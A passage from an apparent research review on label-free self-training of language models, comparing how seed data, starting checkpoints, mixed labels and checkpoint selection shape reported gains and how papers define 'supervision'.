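The example program in *Absolute Zero* only returns its input, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues state that the loop can start without it. The topics in *On-Policy Self-Training* matter more because Sick and colleagues took them, where possible, from the benchmarks' subject categories, such as college mathematics for MMLU. What the model practised therefore depended partly on the tests. Sick and colleagues write that earlier methods relocated external supervision instead of removing it, which also describes their own use of hand-chosen topics.

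Every system also inherits its starting model's earlier training. *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the closed-loop study and most of the *On-Policy Self-Training* experiments began with instruction-tuned models. Qi and colleagues chose such models because a model has to follow instructions to grade its own work. Instruction tuning is not always necessary, though, since *On-Policy Self-Training* also raised the average score of a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 66.7% to 72.7%.

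## Supervised initial stages and small labelled sets

Instruction tuning introduces external labels before a self-training loop starts. Developers can also add them during the loop, either by using correct answers for some problems and self-assigned rewards for the rest, or by choosing as training proceeds which answers are worth paying for. All three make it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the loop.

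### Seed examples written by people

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on its own judgements. In each round the model wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored them on a five-point scale. They then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% before the first round to 20.4% after the second. Its average reply also more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favour long replies.

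Before the loop began, the researchers fine-tuned the base Llama 2 model on 3,200 highly rated prompts and replies that volunteers had written for Open Assistant, a public dataset. They added 1,630 examples of how to grade a reply, selected because they agreed with human rankings. These grading examples raised the model's agreement with people from 65% to 79% when it compared two replies. The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had already trained on human feedback.

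The supervised initial stage therefore achieved the 9.9% win rate, and the loop added about 10 points. The paper gives no AlpacaEval result for a loop without the seed data, so it doesn't show how much the loop depends on that data.

### The starting checkpoint

He et al. compared starting models by training each on DAPO with majority vote. With the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, so nearly every rollout was earning a reward for a wrong answer. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reward accuracy stayed above 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of it, improved at first and collapsed later.

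The two Llama models share a base, so the difference between them is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can delay collapse. The Qwen comparison is less clear because DeepSeek built its model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra maths pretraining. He and colleagues found that this maths model was also stable without DeepSeek's fine-tuning. The base model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the general instruction-tuned version, both reached full agreement among their rollouts by about step 180. Training in maths may therefore have mattered more than learning to follow instructions.

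DeepSeek's model also received supervision from a teacher through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its much larger R1 model, which had learned partly from rewards for correct answers. A self-training loop that starts from the distilled model may use no labels of its own, but its votes benefit from the labels used to train R1.

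### Instruction-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version with self-certainty as the reward. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training steps | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, instruction-tuned | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 86.0 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 77.8 | 82.1 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 59.1 | 75.6 | 80.2 |
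| 80 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 67.0 | 74.5 |

The base model improved and then declined, while the instruction-tuned model only declined. Formatting explains most of the difference on MATH-500. Before training, the base model gave 260 correct answers in the required format and 31 in the wrong format. After 20 steps the numbers were 288 and 1, so the total number of correct answers had fallen slightly, from 291 to 289. An instruction-tuned model already follows the format more reliably and has fewer such answers to recover. By step 40 the base model's total was down to 261. (The paper prints 235, but its own breakdown shows that it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

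Zhang et al. attribute the difference to entropy instead. They averaged the parameters of the base and instruction-tuned models in various proportions and trained the resulting models. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved clearly, while a mixture with 20% gained little or nothing. Initial entropy was 0.81 for the base model, 0.49 for the 15% mixture and 0.44 for the 20% mixture. But averaging the parameters presumably also changes how well a model follows the format, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. He et al. also note that the base models in their comparison started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but did worse.

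Two other models in Zhang and colleagues' study seem to contradict its conclusion that instruction-tuned models gain little. The study lists Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but those are the names of the instruction-tuned releases. With negative token entropy as the reward, their MATH-500 scores rose from 58.7% to 74.8% and from 59.1% to 79.8%, respectively, at their best checkpoints. In the paper's examples, Qwen3-1.7B before this training finds the right answer and then keeps rechecking it until it reaches the 3,072-token limit, so shorter responses probably account for much of the gain.

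### Weak base models

A base model can also be too weak for the loop. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes under the same settings. These are the models' scores on MATH-500, in per cent.

| Training reward | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.4 | 3.8 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Majority vote | 0.0 | 53.6 | 63.8 | 73.6 |
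| Self-certainty | 20.8 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 72.2 |
| Correct answers | 33.8 | 57.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 |

A low starting score does not by itself predict failure. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 3.8% on this test, but it already solved 55.3% of GSM8K problems and gained about 50 points from majority vote. Early in training, the smallest model's rollouts often contained no correct answer, so the majority answer was wrong. Using correct answers for the reward still raised its score by about 10 points, so it could learn from the problems when the reward was accurate.

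Problem difficulty also mattered. The smallest model did best when it trained only on the two easiest of five levels, and it nearly collapsed when training included the fourth. Roy and colleagues therefore ordered the problems from easy to hard, added synthetic problems of known difficulty, and skipped any problem where no answer appeared at least twice among eight rollouts. With these changes, the smallest model reached 32.8% without being given correct answers. The method still requires judging how hard each problem is, and they used example problems from each level to guide the model that wrote the synthetic ones.

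He et al. found the opposite effect of size, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base remaining stable for longer than Qwen3-4B-Base. The two findings are compatible if a model needs some minimum ability before its votes are useful, and larger models above that minimum settle on their answers faster. Neither study tested this explanation.

### More stable, but with less to gain?

A supervised stage may make a model more stable but leave it less to gain from self-training, which would reconcile these results. He and colleagues found that the base Llama model collapsed earliest and the instruction-tuned one last, which fits the first half of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B models fit the second half.

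Other results fit neither pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was about as unstable as its base model, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost accuracy from the first measurement. Some tuned models had considerable room to improve. When He and colleagues had models grade their own solutions to the Countdown number game, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from above 60% to above 80%. It succeeded with both grading prompts they tried, while the base model succeeded with only one. In a comparison of seven models, those that lasted longest before collapsing under majority-vote training also tended to gain the most from ordinary training with correct answers.

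The results make more sense if stability and early gains have different causes. Stability depends largely on how often the majority answer to a training problem is correct, and maths pretraining and distillation can raise that rate. Early gains depend on how many correct answers the model loses to formatting errors, excessive length or chance. Instruction tuning often reduces formatting errors, but a tuned model can still lose answers by writing too much. A very weak base model has unreliable majority answers and few lost answers to recover, so it gains little and becomes unstable. This is an interpretation, since none of these studies varied the two causes separately.

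### Mixing labels into the loop

The simplest mixed loop uses the ordinary reward for problems with known answers and an intrinsic reward for the rest. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, found that the unlabelled problems added little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 1,000 labelled problems averaged 39.4% on six maths benchmarks. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems raised the average to 40.0% with token entropy or self-certainty as the intrinsic reward, and lowered it to 39.2% with majority vote.

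Their own method, TraPO, uses the labelled problems to decide which unlabelled ones to trust:

1. During a warm-up of several passes over the data, the model trains only on the labelled problems, but it also answers the unlabelled ones.
2. After each pass, the method records a pass rate for every problem. For a labelled problem, this is the share of correct rollouts. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that agree with the majority answer.
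3. The successive pass rates of a problem form its trajectory. The method compares each unlabelled problem's trajectory with the average trajectory of the labelled problems, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when one trajectory is an exact multiple of the other.
4. After the warm-up, training adds the unlabelled problems that are among the most similar 10% or whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Their trajectories then count towards the average.

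The model's majority answer to an unlabelled problem should be more likely to be right if the model is learning that problem in the same way as problems with known answers. Yang and colleagues checked this against the true answers and found that accuracy was over 40% higher for the tenth of problems with the best match than for the tenth with the worst.

The similarity formula is a weak filter, however. Suppose the average pass rate on labelled problems rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unlabelled problem whose rollouts agree at rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 has a similarity of almost 1. If the rollouts agree completely every time, the similarity is still 0.93, and if agreement falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.3, it is 0.70. All three problems would pass a threshold of 0.5, the value used for the paper's main result. The formula also can't reject a wrong answer whose share of the votes rises at the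 same pace as the average pass rate on labelled problems.

The method nevertheless did well in the experiments.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Best intrinsic reward | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3 |
| Correct answers | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4 |
| Best simple mixture | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40.0 |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6 |
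| Correct answers | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1 |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6 |
| Correct answers | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5 |

TraPO scores 4.3 points higher than the best method without labels, but training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone gives 1.1 of those points. TraPO also trained for longer. According to the paper, it ran for about 26 hours on eight processors with 4,000 problems, while the unlabelled runs with 45,000 problems took about 11 hours, also on eight processors.

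With 4,000 labels, TraPO matched the average score of a model trained on 45,000. The abstract says TraPO did better on every benchmark, but in the results it scored lower on AIME 2024 and AMC.

The length of the warm-up made a large difference to average accuracy, which was 39.2% after two passes, 42.6% after five, 43.1% after eight and 42.1% after twelve. These results don't isolate the value of a supervised initial stage, because a longer warm-up also gives the filter longer trajectories to compare. The labelled problems also remain in training after the warm-up, and Yang and colleagues did not test a version that drops them.

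The gains were smaller with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went from 17.1% to 20.7% with TraPO and to 19.5% with majority vote alone. Yang and colleagues observe that labels guide the choice of unlabelled problems better when training on those labels also improves the model, and they recommend TraPO mainly for such cases. DeepSeek's Qwen model still improved after distillation, rising from 38.8% to 42.8% with majority vote, 45.3% with TraPO and 47.3% with correct answers.

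### Buying labels during training

TraPO starts with a fixed set of labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, instead let the training procedure choose which problems to label, up to a limit of 20%. They first confirmed that wrong pseudo-labels were the main cause of collapse in their runs. Training remained stable when they used the known answers to remove problems whose majority answer was wrong.

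Some wrong pseudo-labels do more harm than others. To measure this, the researchers compare the GRPO advantages that the rollouts receive under the pseudo-label, Ã, with those they would receive under the correct answer, A. The corrective advantage gap is the distance between the two lists:

‖A − Ã‖ = √Σᵢ(Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)².

In the running example, the pseudo-label is A. If A is correct, the gap is zero, so obtaining the true label would change nothing. The gap is about 5.5 if B is correct, 5.0 if C is correct, and 3.2 if the correct answer is F, which appears in no rollout.

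Computing the gap requires the correct answer, so the method, CARE, has to predict the gap instead. One small neural network estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right, using the model's internal states, response lengths and the spread of answers. Problems with the most reliable majorities keep their pseudo-labels, but with a weaker update when that estimated probability is lower. For the rest, a second network predicts how many of the minority rollouts are correct, which is enough to estimate the gap. CARE obtains labels for the problems with the largest estimated gaps and discards the others. These labels also train both networks.

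The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in per cent.

| Source of the answers | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Labels for the 20% with the largest true gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
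| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems improved on majority vote alone by at most 0.1 points. Simple mixing also gave weak results in *TRAPO*. Wrong votes on the unlabelled problems seem to cancel much of the benefit of the labels, since Wang and colleagues found that training on the labelled fifth alone worked better than adding the pseudo-labelled problems. CARE probably outperforms selection by true gaps for the same reason, as it discards many doubtful problems while the other method trains on all of them.

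Removing the pseudo-labels that remained after CARE's filtering lowered accuracy with all three models, so they still had some value. But a 20% label budget isn't small in absolute terms. For the whole of DAPO, it would mean about 3,500 labels per pass, and the experiments ran for two passes.

### Separating the initial stage from the loop

Measuring the contribution of a supervised stage takes four results on the same test. Let N be the accuracy with neither stage nor loop, S with the stage only, L with the loop only, and B with both. The loop adds L − N when it starts from the original model and B − S when it follows the stage. The stage therefore changes the effect of the loop by

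(B − S) − (L − N).

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, 20 steps of self-certainty training raise the base model's MATH-500 score from 52.4 to 58.3 but lower the instruction-tuned model's from 63.6 to 62.1, so the effect is 7.4 points worse for the instruction-tuned model. After 80 steps, both models score below where they started, the base model by 7.0 points and the instruction-tuned model by 14.0.

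The same comparison works for labels mixed into a loop if S stands for training on the labels alone. With 1,000 labels in *TRAPO*, N is 19.0, S is 39.4, L is 38.3 and B is 42.6. Comparing only N with B would show a gain of 23.6 points, but the unlabelled problems added only 3.2 points to what the labels achieved alone. The labels alone and the loop alone brought the model to nearly the same score, which suggests that they largely brought out the same abilities. These comparisons are rough because L comes from training on 45,000 unlabelled problems and B from 3,000 that TraPO had filtered.

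| Study | Neither | Stage or labels only | Loop only | Both | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, on AlpacaEval | No | Yes | No | Yes | No loop without seed data |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly curves; the distilled Qwen model has a different base |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The stage is Qwen's full instruction tuning |
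| Roy and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Correct answers replace the intrinsic reward in a separate run |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Different amounts of unlabelled data; labels stay in the loop |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as curves | Yes | Yes | Labels enter during the loop, not before it |

None of these studies reports all four results for a small supervised stage that ends before the loop begins. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses such a stage but reports only two of the results. The studies that report all four use either large-scale fine-tuning or labels that stay in training throughout.

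## What counts as supervision

Every loop described so far depends on people somewhere, even when its training reward uses no external labels. Researchers disagree about which kinds of dependence count as supervision. Four definitions are worth comparing. A training run could count as supervised if

- stored answers or human ratings help to compute the training reward (the label definition);
- people did any work on the task (the effort definition);
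- anything outside the model indicates which outputs are correct (the information definition);
- the run contains anything whose removal would change the result (the removal definition).

### How papers use the word

He et al. define unsupervised reinforcement learning as learning from rewards "derived without relying on human efforts". Some of the methods they include fit only the narrower phrase in their abstract, "without ground truth labels". For example, they accept compilers and the proof checker Lean as sources of unsupervised reward, although people wrote both. Another of their examples, Nemotron-CrossThink, fits neither phrase. It turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice problems that a program can grade without new annotation, but the stored answers still determine the reward.

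Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, count feedback from an environment as external supervision, along with correct solutions and help from larger models. By that standard *Absolute Zero*, which relies on Python, is supervised, whereas He and colleagues class it as unsupervised.

Li and colleagues' own method samples several rollouts from the model for each problem. If at least half reach the same answer, a copy of the model receives one of them as a hint and guides the original's training on the rollouts that disagreed. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose by 8.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 10.7 for Qwen3-8B when the models answered without extended reasoning. The method still uses 30,000 problem statements from an existing dataset, a rule for finding the final answer, and models that had already been post-trained.

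Other papers define supervision differently. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) also rules out verifiers. *DE-Venus* (2026) classifies majority vote as "weak supervision", and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes label-free training as deriving "supervision from model outputs". By that usage, any training signal counts as supervision. Yang and colleagues' overview of self-improvement excludes only "continuous human-in-the-loop supervision" and allows teachers, verifiers and reward models.

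Sick and colleagues write that "external supervision is relocated rather than removed" in four earlier kinds of post-training. Imitation needs reference solutions, reinforcement learning needs correct answers, distillation needs a stronger teacher, and self-distillation typically needs a correct solution as a hint. They do not apply the phrase to their own method. Their comparison table has columns for human-written questions and human-written answers, and marks their method as using neither. It has no column for the hand-chosen topics, which they list as a limitation, or for the starting model's instruction tuning.

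Translation research had a similar dispute some years earlier. *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers who matched word representations across languages regarded words spelled the same in both languages as weak supervision and worked hard to avoid them. Researchers in unsupervised machine translation often relied on these words and still called their systems unsupervised.

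### A test for outside information

A signal can come from outside the model and have nothing to do with correctness, so the information definition needs a test. Take two problems on which the rollouts split as in the running example, with four for A, three for B and one each for C, D and E, but where A is correct in the first problem and B in the second. If the rewards differ between the problems because the correct answers differ, they carry outside information about correctness. Majority vote rewards A in both problems, so its rewards carry none. A stored answer key does provide this information, since it rewards A in the first problem and B in the second.

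The test compares rewards for the same pattern of rollouts because the correct answer to a maths problem already follows from its wording. In that sense, Lean does a calculation without adding any facts. But if the model has not done that calculation reliably, Lean's result adds information that was not in the model's output.

### Six hard cases

| Case | Labels in the reward? | Human effort? | Outside information about correctness? | Would removal change the result? |
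|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over answers found by a human-written rule | No | Yes, once | Usually none | Yes |
| Lean checker | Only if automatic verdicts count as labels | Yes, mostly once | Yes | Yes |
| Second model as judge | Only if automatic verdicts count as labels | Yes, in the judge's training | Yes, if its scores track correctness | Yes |
| Written principles applied by the model | No | Yes, but little | Yes, in general terms | Yes, unless the model would behave that way anyway |
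| Human-written problems without answers | No | Yes | Very little | Depends on what replaces them |
| Base model pretrained on worked solutions | No | Yes, though for other purposes | None during the loop, much before it | Yes |

**The extraction rule.** Suppose that A is 3, B is "1/2", C is "0.5" and D is "2/4". A rule that compares the exact text selects A, with four votes. A rule that recognises equal numbers selects one half, with five votes. This second rule changes the pseudo-label, so it is supervision under the removal definition. It is also supervision under the effort definition, since somebody wrote it. It is not supervision under the information definition, because it would merge the three forms whether or not one half was correct. A rule that accepted only whole numbers would be supervision under the information definition if people knew that all the correct answers were whole,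 since it would exclude some wrong ones.

Human-written rules can also supply labels directly. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) had users write short programs that label examples, such as a rule for deciding whether a sentence claims that a gene causes a disease. The programs may contradict each other, so the method estimates each one's accuracy from their pattern of agreement, without any correct labels. This resembles a vote among rollouts, but the votes come from rules people wrote about what the answer should be. Ratner and colleagues call this weak supervision, and it also counts as supervision under the information definition.

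The label definition does not settle whether the Lean checker counts as supervision, because it does not say whether a label must exist before training begins. Lean checks answers during training, and nobody has to know the answers in advance. Under the effort definition, Lean does count as supervision, because people built it and the software that translates problems into it. He et al.'s description of such rewards makes sense only if "human efforts" means work on each additional answer.

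In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu et al., 2025), one Llama model both wrote requests and answered them, while a separate reward model scored the answers. People probably helped curate the reward model's training data, since the title of its paper, which *J-Zero* cites, mentions "human-AI synergy". The full method adds a score from a copy of the starting model, which follows a seven-point checklist the researchers wrote.

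The trained model beat its instruction-tuned starting version in 40.6% of comparisons, compared with 40.9% for reinforcement learning on existing requests from the Alpaca dataset. A model compared with itself would win about a third of the time, because ties count separately. The result is good evidence that training can work without existing requests. But both runs used the same reward model, so it doesn't show that an outside judge is unnecessary.

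A signal from outside the model does not necessarily supply information. Gorbett and Shirazi used a verifier with random parameters, so its scores could not have depended on which answers were right.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful replies without human labels of harm. The model criticised and revised its own replies using a list of about ten written principles, and later judged which of two replies fitted a principle better. The researchers call the list the "only human oversight", but this applies only to harmlessness. The starting assistant had learned from human feedback on helpfulness, and the final reward model was also trained on human helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers had also written many of the prompts that provoked harmful replies.

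Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single principle could be enough in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, and found that general and specific principles were both useful. A short text can contain a lot of outside information. For example, one sentence would be enough to state the preference for poems about the sun that Wen and colleagues invented, which their unsupervised method could not discover.

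Writing 17,000 maths problems takes far more work than writing ten principles, but problems without answers don't show which answers are correct. They do provide questions with definite answers, which a model's own questions may lack. Removing the human-written problems doesn't necessarily hurt performance. In Sick and colleagues' comparison, self-written questions led to average scores 1.0 to 2.8 points higher than human-written questions with self-generated answers. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the questions.

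Pretraining text, including any worked solutions in it, affects the loop only through the starting model. The test for outside information holds the rollouts fixed, so by that test the worked solutions add nothing during the loop, although they may be the main reason why the model's majority answers are often right. Majority vote ruined the smallest base model that Roy and colleagues trained but improved the others. Anyone who claims that training used no outside information therefore has to say from what point in training they are counting.

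The effort definition classes all six cases as supervised, so it can't distinguish between them. The removal definition does nearly the same, and taken literally it would also count the random seed and the learning rate. It can also miss real supervision: if a run has an answer key and a Lean checker that always give the same verdicts as each other, removing either one changes nothing, so neither would count. Removal works better as an experiment to measure how much an input matters than as a definition of supervision.

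The label definition is easy to apply to a stored answer key, and "label-free" is a fair description of a reward if it means only that there is no such key. But the definition puts a majority vote in the same class as a list of principles. The information definition separates them and identifies the property that matters most for reward hacking, which is whether the reward can respond when the model becomes confidently wrong.

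### Human choices in unlabelled data

Lao (2026) argues in *Position*, an ICML paper on computer vision, that unlabelled data still carry human supervision, and identifies two main routes by which this happens.

One way supervision can enter is through the choice of data. In an ordinary image search for "tiger", most photographs show the animal in the centre in a typical pose, and in a search for "cup", the handles often point to the right. Photographers chose those views, and a model trained on such images learns from their choices without seeing a label.

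Supervision can also enter through the training objective. Some methods alter an image in two ways and train the model to treat both versions as the same. This assumes that the image has one main object and that the alterations preserve its identity. Mirroring is harmless for a photograph of a dog but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. Lao also reports that a family of vision models trained with such objectives did worse on a standard test when researchers added more images not centred on one object. According to Lao, supervision in such cases comes from the fit between the data and the objective.

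To see how researchers use the terms, Lao had a language model examine all 17,435 papers from the vision conference CVPR between 2015 and 2025. The share describing unsupervised or self-supervised methods rose from 10.13% in 2015 to 22.17% in 2021, then fell to 12.85% in 2025. The share with "unsupervised" in the title fell from nearly 4% in 2021 to about 1% in 2025. Lao's team checked by hand all 287 papers from 2020 to 2025 with that word in the title and found that a growing share relied on a model someone else had pretrained.

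These counts show that "unsupervised" increasingly describes methods that inherit their starting point. Lao presents the counts as descriptive, and they don't measure how much human choices contributed to any result. The argument for hidden supervision depends on the examples of data and objectives. Lao also accepts that some useful assumptions come from geometry or motion rather than from human preferences, and asks authors to disclose their assumptions whatever the source.

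Much of the argument also applies to language models. Majority vote relies on each problem having one answer and on agreement tending to indicate correctness. People also choose training problems that fit these conditions, just as they choose images with one main object. Methods that rephrase a question rely on the new wording preserving the answer. Sick and colleagues made the same kind of choice when they extended their method to images, checking answers on altered versions of each image but excluding mirrored ones, because mirroring changes the answers to questions about left and right.

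The argument is stronger for language in one respect, because unlabelled text often contains a question together with its answer and an explanation, whereas a photograph of a tiger does not normally contain the word "tiger". Lao's categories, however, are less useful for language. They are meant to separate methods that depend on pretraining from those that learn directly from the data, but nearly all the self-training loops in this literature start from a pretrained model. The useful comparison for language models is between different kinds of pretraining.

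### If every method depends on human choices

Someone could reply that all learning depends on human choices, which would make the distinction between supervised and unsupervised training meaningless. *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?* (Odaibo, 2019) takes this view furthest, arguing that no existing algorithm is truly unsupervised. When an algorithm clusters points, for example, their positions guide it much as labels would.

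Odaibo still distinguishes between methods, but proposes replacing the old terms with "internal" supervision, which comes from the data, and "external" supervision, which attaches outside meaning to the data. This distinction is similar to the one between a majority vote and a stored answer key.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, challenge the distinction from the other side. Many standard models predict a weighted sum of the training labels,

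f(x) = s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of example i and the weight sᵢ depends on how x relates to that example. Allerbo and Schön chose all the weights without looking at the labels and added the labels only afterwards. The resulting models, including neural networks, performed about as well as ordinary ones. They conclude that the difference between the two kinds of learning is "less fundamental than it may appear".

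The experiments show that labels can be introduced later than usual. Labels are still necessary, because the formula gives no prediction without the y values. Similarly, when a language model has acquired its knowledge in pretraining, the success of a later stage without labels doesn't show where that knowledge came from.

Artetxe and colleagues offer a more useful way to divide human contributions. They accept that any learning needs assumptions, for example that words with the same meaning occur in similar contexts across languages. But they treat a shared alphabet as a separate signal that links particular words. In self-training, the belief that frequent answers tend to be right is an assumption about problems in general, while a Lean verdict is a signal about a particular answer. This division fits Lao's reply to the objection, which is that authors have more reason to state their assumptions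 if assumptions are unavoidable.

The amount of human input can also vary widely. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two randomly initialized networks, a generator and a learner. The generator wrote short programs, a simple simulated computer ran them, and the learner trained to predict the resulting bytes. The generator received a higher reward when a program's output would move the learner's parameters in the direction of its recent training.

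Neither network trained on natural data, yet the learner got better at predicting real text, images, speech and music as the researchers used more computing power. It improved much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed random distribution. People still designed the reward, after trying several alternatives, and tuned the settings partly on web text and DNA. The learner predicts bytes and is far from a useful assistant, but its training included no worked solutions, which makes it very different from a loop that starts with a Qwen model.

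### Human work and answers that nobody knows

He et al. mention the two usual reasons for avoiding supervision: labels cost too much, and for some tasks nobody can supply them. These reasons call for different evidence.

One question about supervision is how human work grows with the amount of training. If labelling a problem takes five minutes and building a checker takes 200 hours, labelling takes less work up to 2,400 problems, and the checker takes less beyond that. Calling the checker "unsupervised" hides this comparison and the option of collecting a few labels.

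Artetxe and colleagues made a similar point about translation. Researchers had justified fully unsupervised methods by the lack of translated text for rare languages. But one collection of translated text covered 343 languages, averaging about 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair, while Wikipedia, a common source of untranslated text, existed in only 307. They concluded that developers who want the best system should use whatever translations exist, and that fully unsupervised research is valuable mainly as a scientific test or where supervision is impossible. Most self-training experiments in maths are scientific tests of this kind, because the answers exist but are withheld.

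Whether a method works where nobody knows the answer is a separate question, and a low cost doesn't settle it.

| Source of the signal | Human work for each new problem | If nobody knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Somebody has to solve it | Not available |
| Lean checker | Little, if software translates the problem | Works if the system finds a proof and the translation is faithful |
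| Majority vote | None | Available, but nobody can tell whether the majority is right |
| Judge trained on human preferences | None | Available, but may repeat people's mistakes |
| Labels for easier tasks | None | Works only if the training carries over to the harder task |

A method that relies on human effort can still go beyond what people already know. For example, a mathematician can state a conjecture that nobody has proved, and Lean can check a proof that no person has found. But a judge that needs no new human work may still depend on mistaken human opinions.

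Wen and colleagues tested their method on a task that people do badly: deciding which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time. The unsupervised method reached about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels, so a model can outperform the people who would otherwise have supervised it. The researchers could confirm this result because the bloggers had stated their own gender. For a question that nobody can answer, they would have had only the model's labels.

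Canavan and colleagues face the same limit. They scored all their tests with known answers, and point out that such answers would not be available for real tasks beyond human ability. They also study methods that use labels to reach such tasks. In one, they trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to harder questions. This method is supervised under all four definitions, but it has the same purpose as the unsupervised methods. It too was unreliable on their difficult datasets, and combining the two approaches helped only partly.

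## Labels used to tune, stop and choose

Correct answers can affect a self-trained model even if they are never part of its reward, because researchers use them to compare settings, decide when to stop training and choose which saved version of the model to report. These selection labels matter a great deal in self-training because accuracy often rises and then falls. A single run can therefore produce both a much better model and a much worse one.

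### How far a choice can move a result

In a hypothetical run, a model starts at 30% accuracy, and the researchers save 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. The best checkpoint scores 45%, a gain of 15 points, and the last scores 12%, a loss of 18. The training is the same whichever one the researchers report, so the 33-point difference comes entirely from the choice of checkpoint.

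Picking one of 20 checkpoints conveys very little information, at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The answer to a single AIME problem, a whole number from 0 to 999, can carry about 10 bits. Selection labels don't train the model, since all 20 checkpoints exist before anyone looks at the answers. But without some answers, a developer might not know which checkpoint to keep.

The limit grows with the number of options. Ten settings with 20 checkpoints each give 200 candidates and a limit of about 7.6 bits. If researchers pick the best of one run's 20 checkpoints separately for each of five benchmarks, the limit is about 22 bits, and the average they report may not be the score of any single model.

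Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test problems also inflates that score, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a 40% chance of solving each of 30 problems. With one rollout per problem, a checkpoint's score typically varies by about 9 points, and the best of the 20 scores is on average about 17 points too high. With 32 rollouts per problem, the excess shrinks to about 3 points. Choosing on separate validation problems avoids this bias.

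Bai and colleagues report scores for both the best and the last checkpoint of a real run, their reproduction of SRT with Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, the best checkpoint scored 31.7 points higher than the last. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy went from 34.4% before training to 38.3% at the best checkpoint and 28.5% at the last. The choice of checkpoint therefore determines whether SRT appears to help or harm on these two tests. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 0.8% before training, 12.5% at the best checkpoint and 7.5% at the last, so the choice affects only the size of the gain. The researchers picked the best checkpoint by hand, which they call impractical for continuous training and deployment.

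### Earlier evidence from parsing and prompting

Researchers had met the same problem in older systems. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, studied parsers that learn to divide sentences into nested phrases without seeing any correct divisions. Many papers on such parsers had nevertheless used a development set of 1,700 correctly divided sentences to tune settings or stop training.

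They tuned four unsupervised parsers with different numbers of these labelled sentences. When they used none, they tuned on a measure that needs no labels, such as how well the model predicted the words of the development set. They also trained a supervised parser on the same labels, keeping a few back for tuning. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser found.

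| Parser | 0 labels | 15 labels | 55 labels | 1,700 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| DIORA | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
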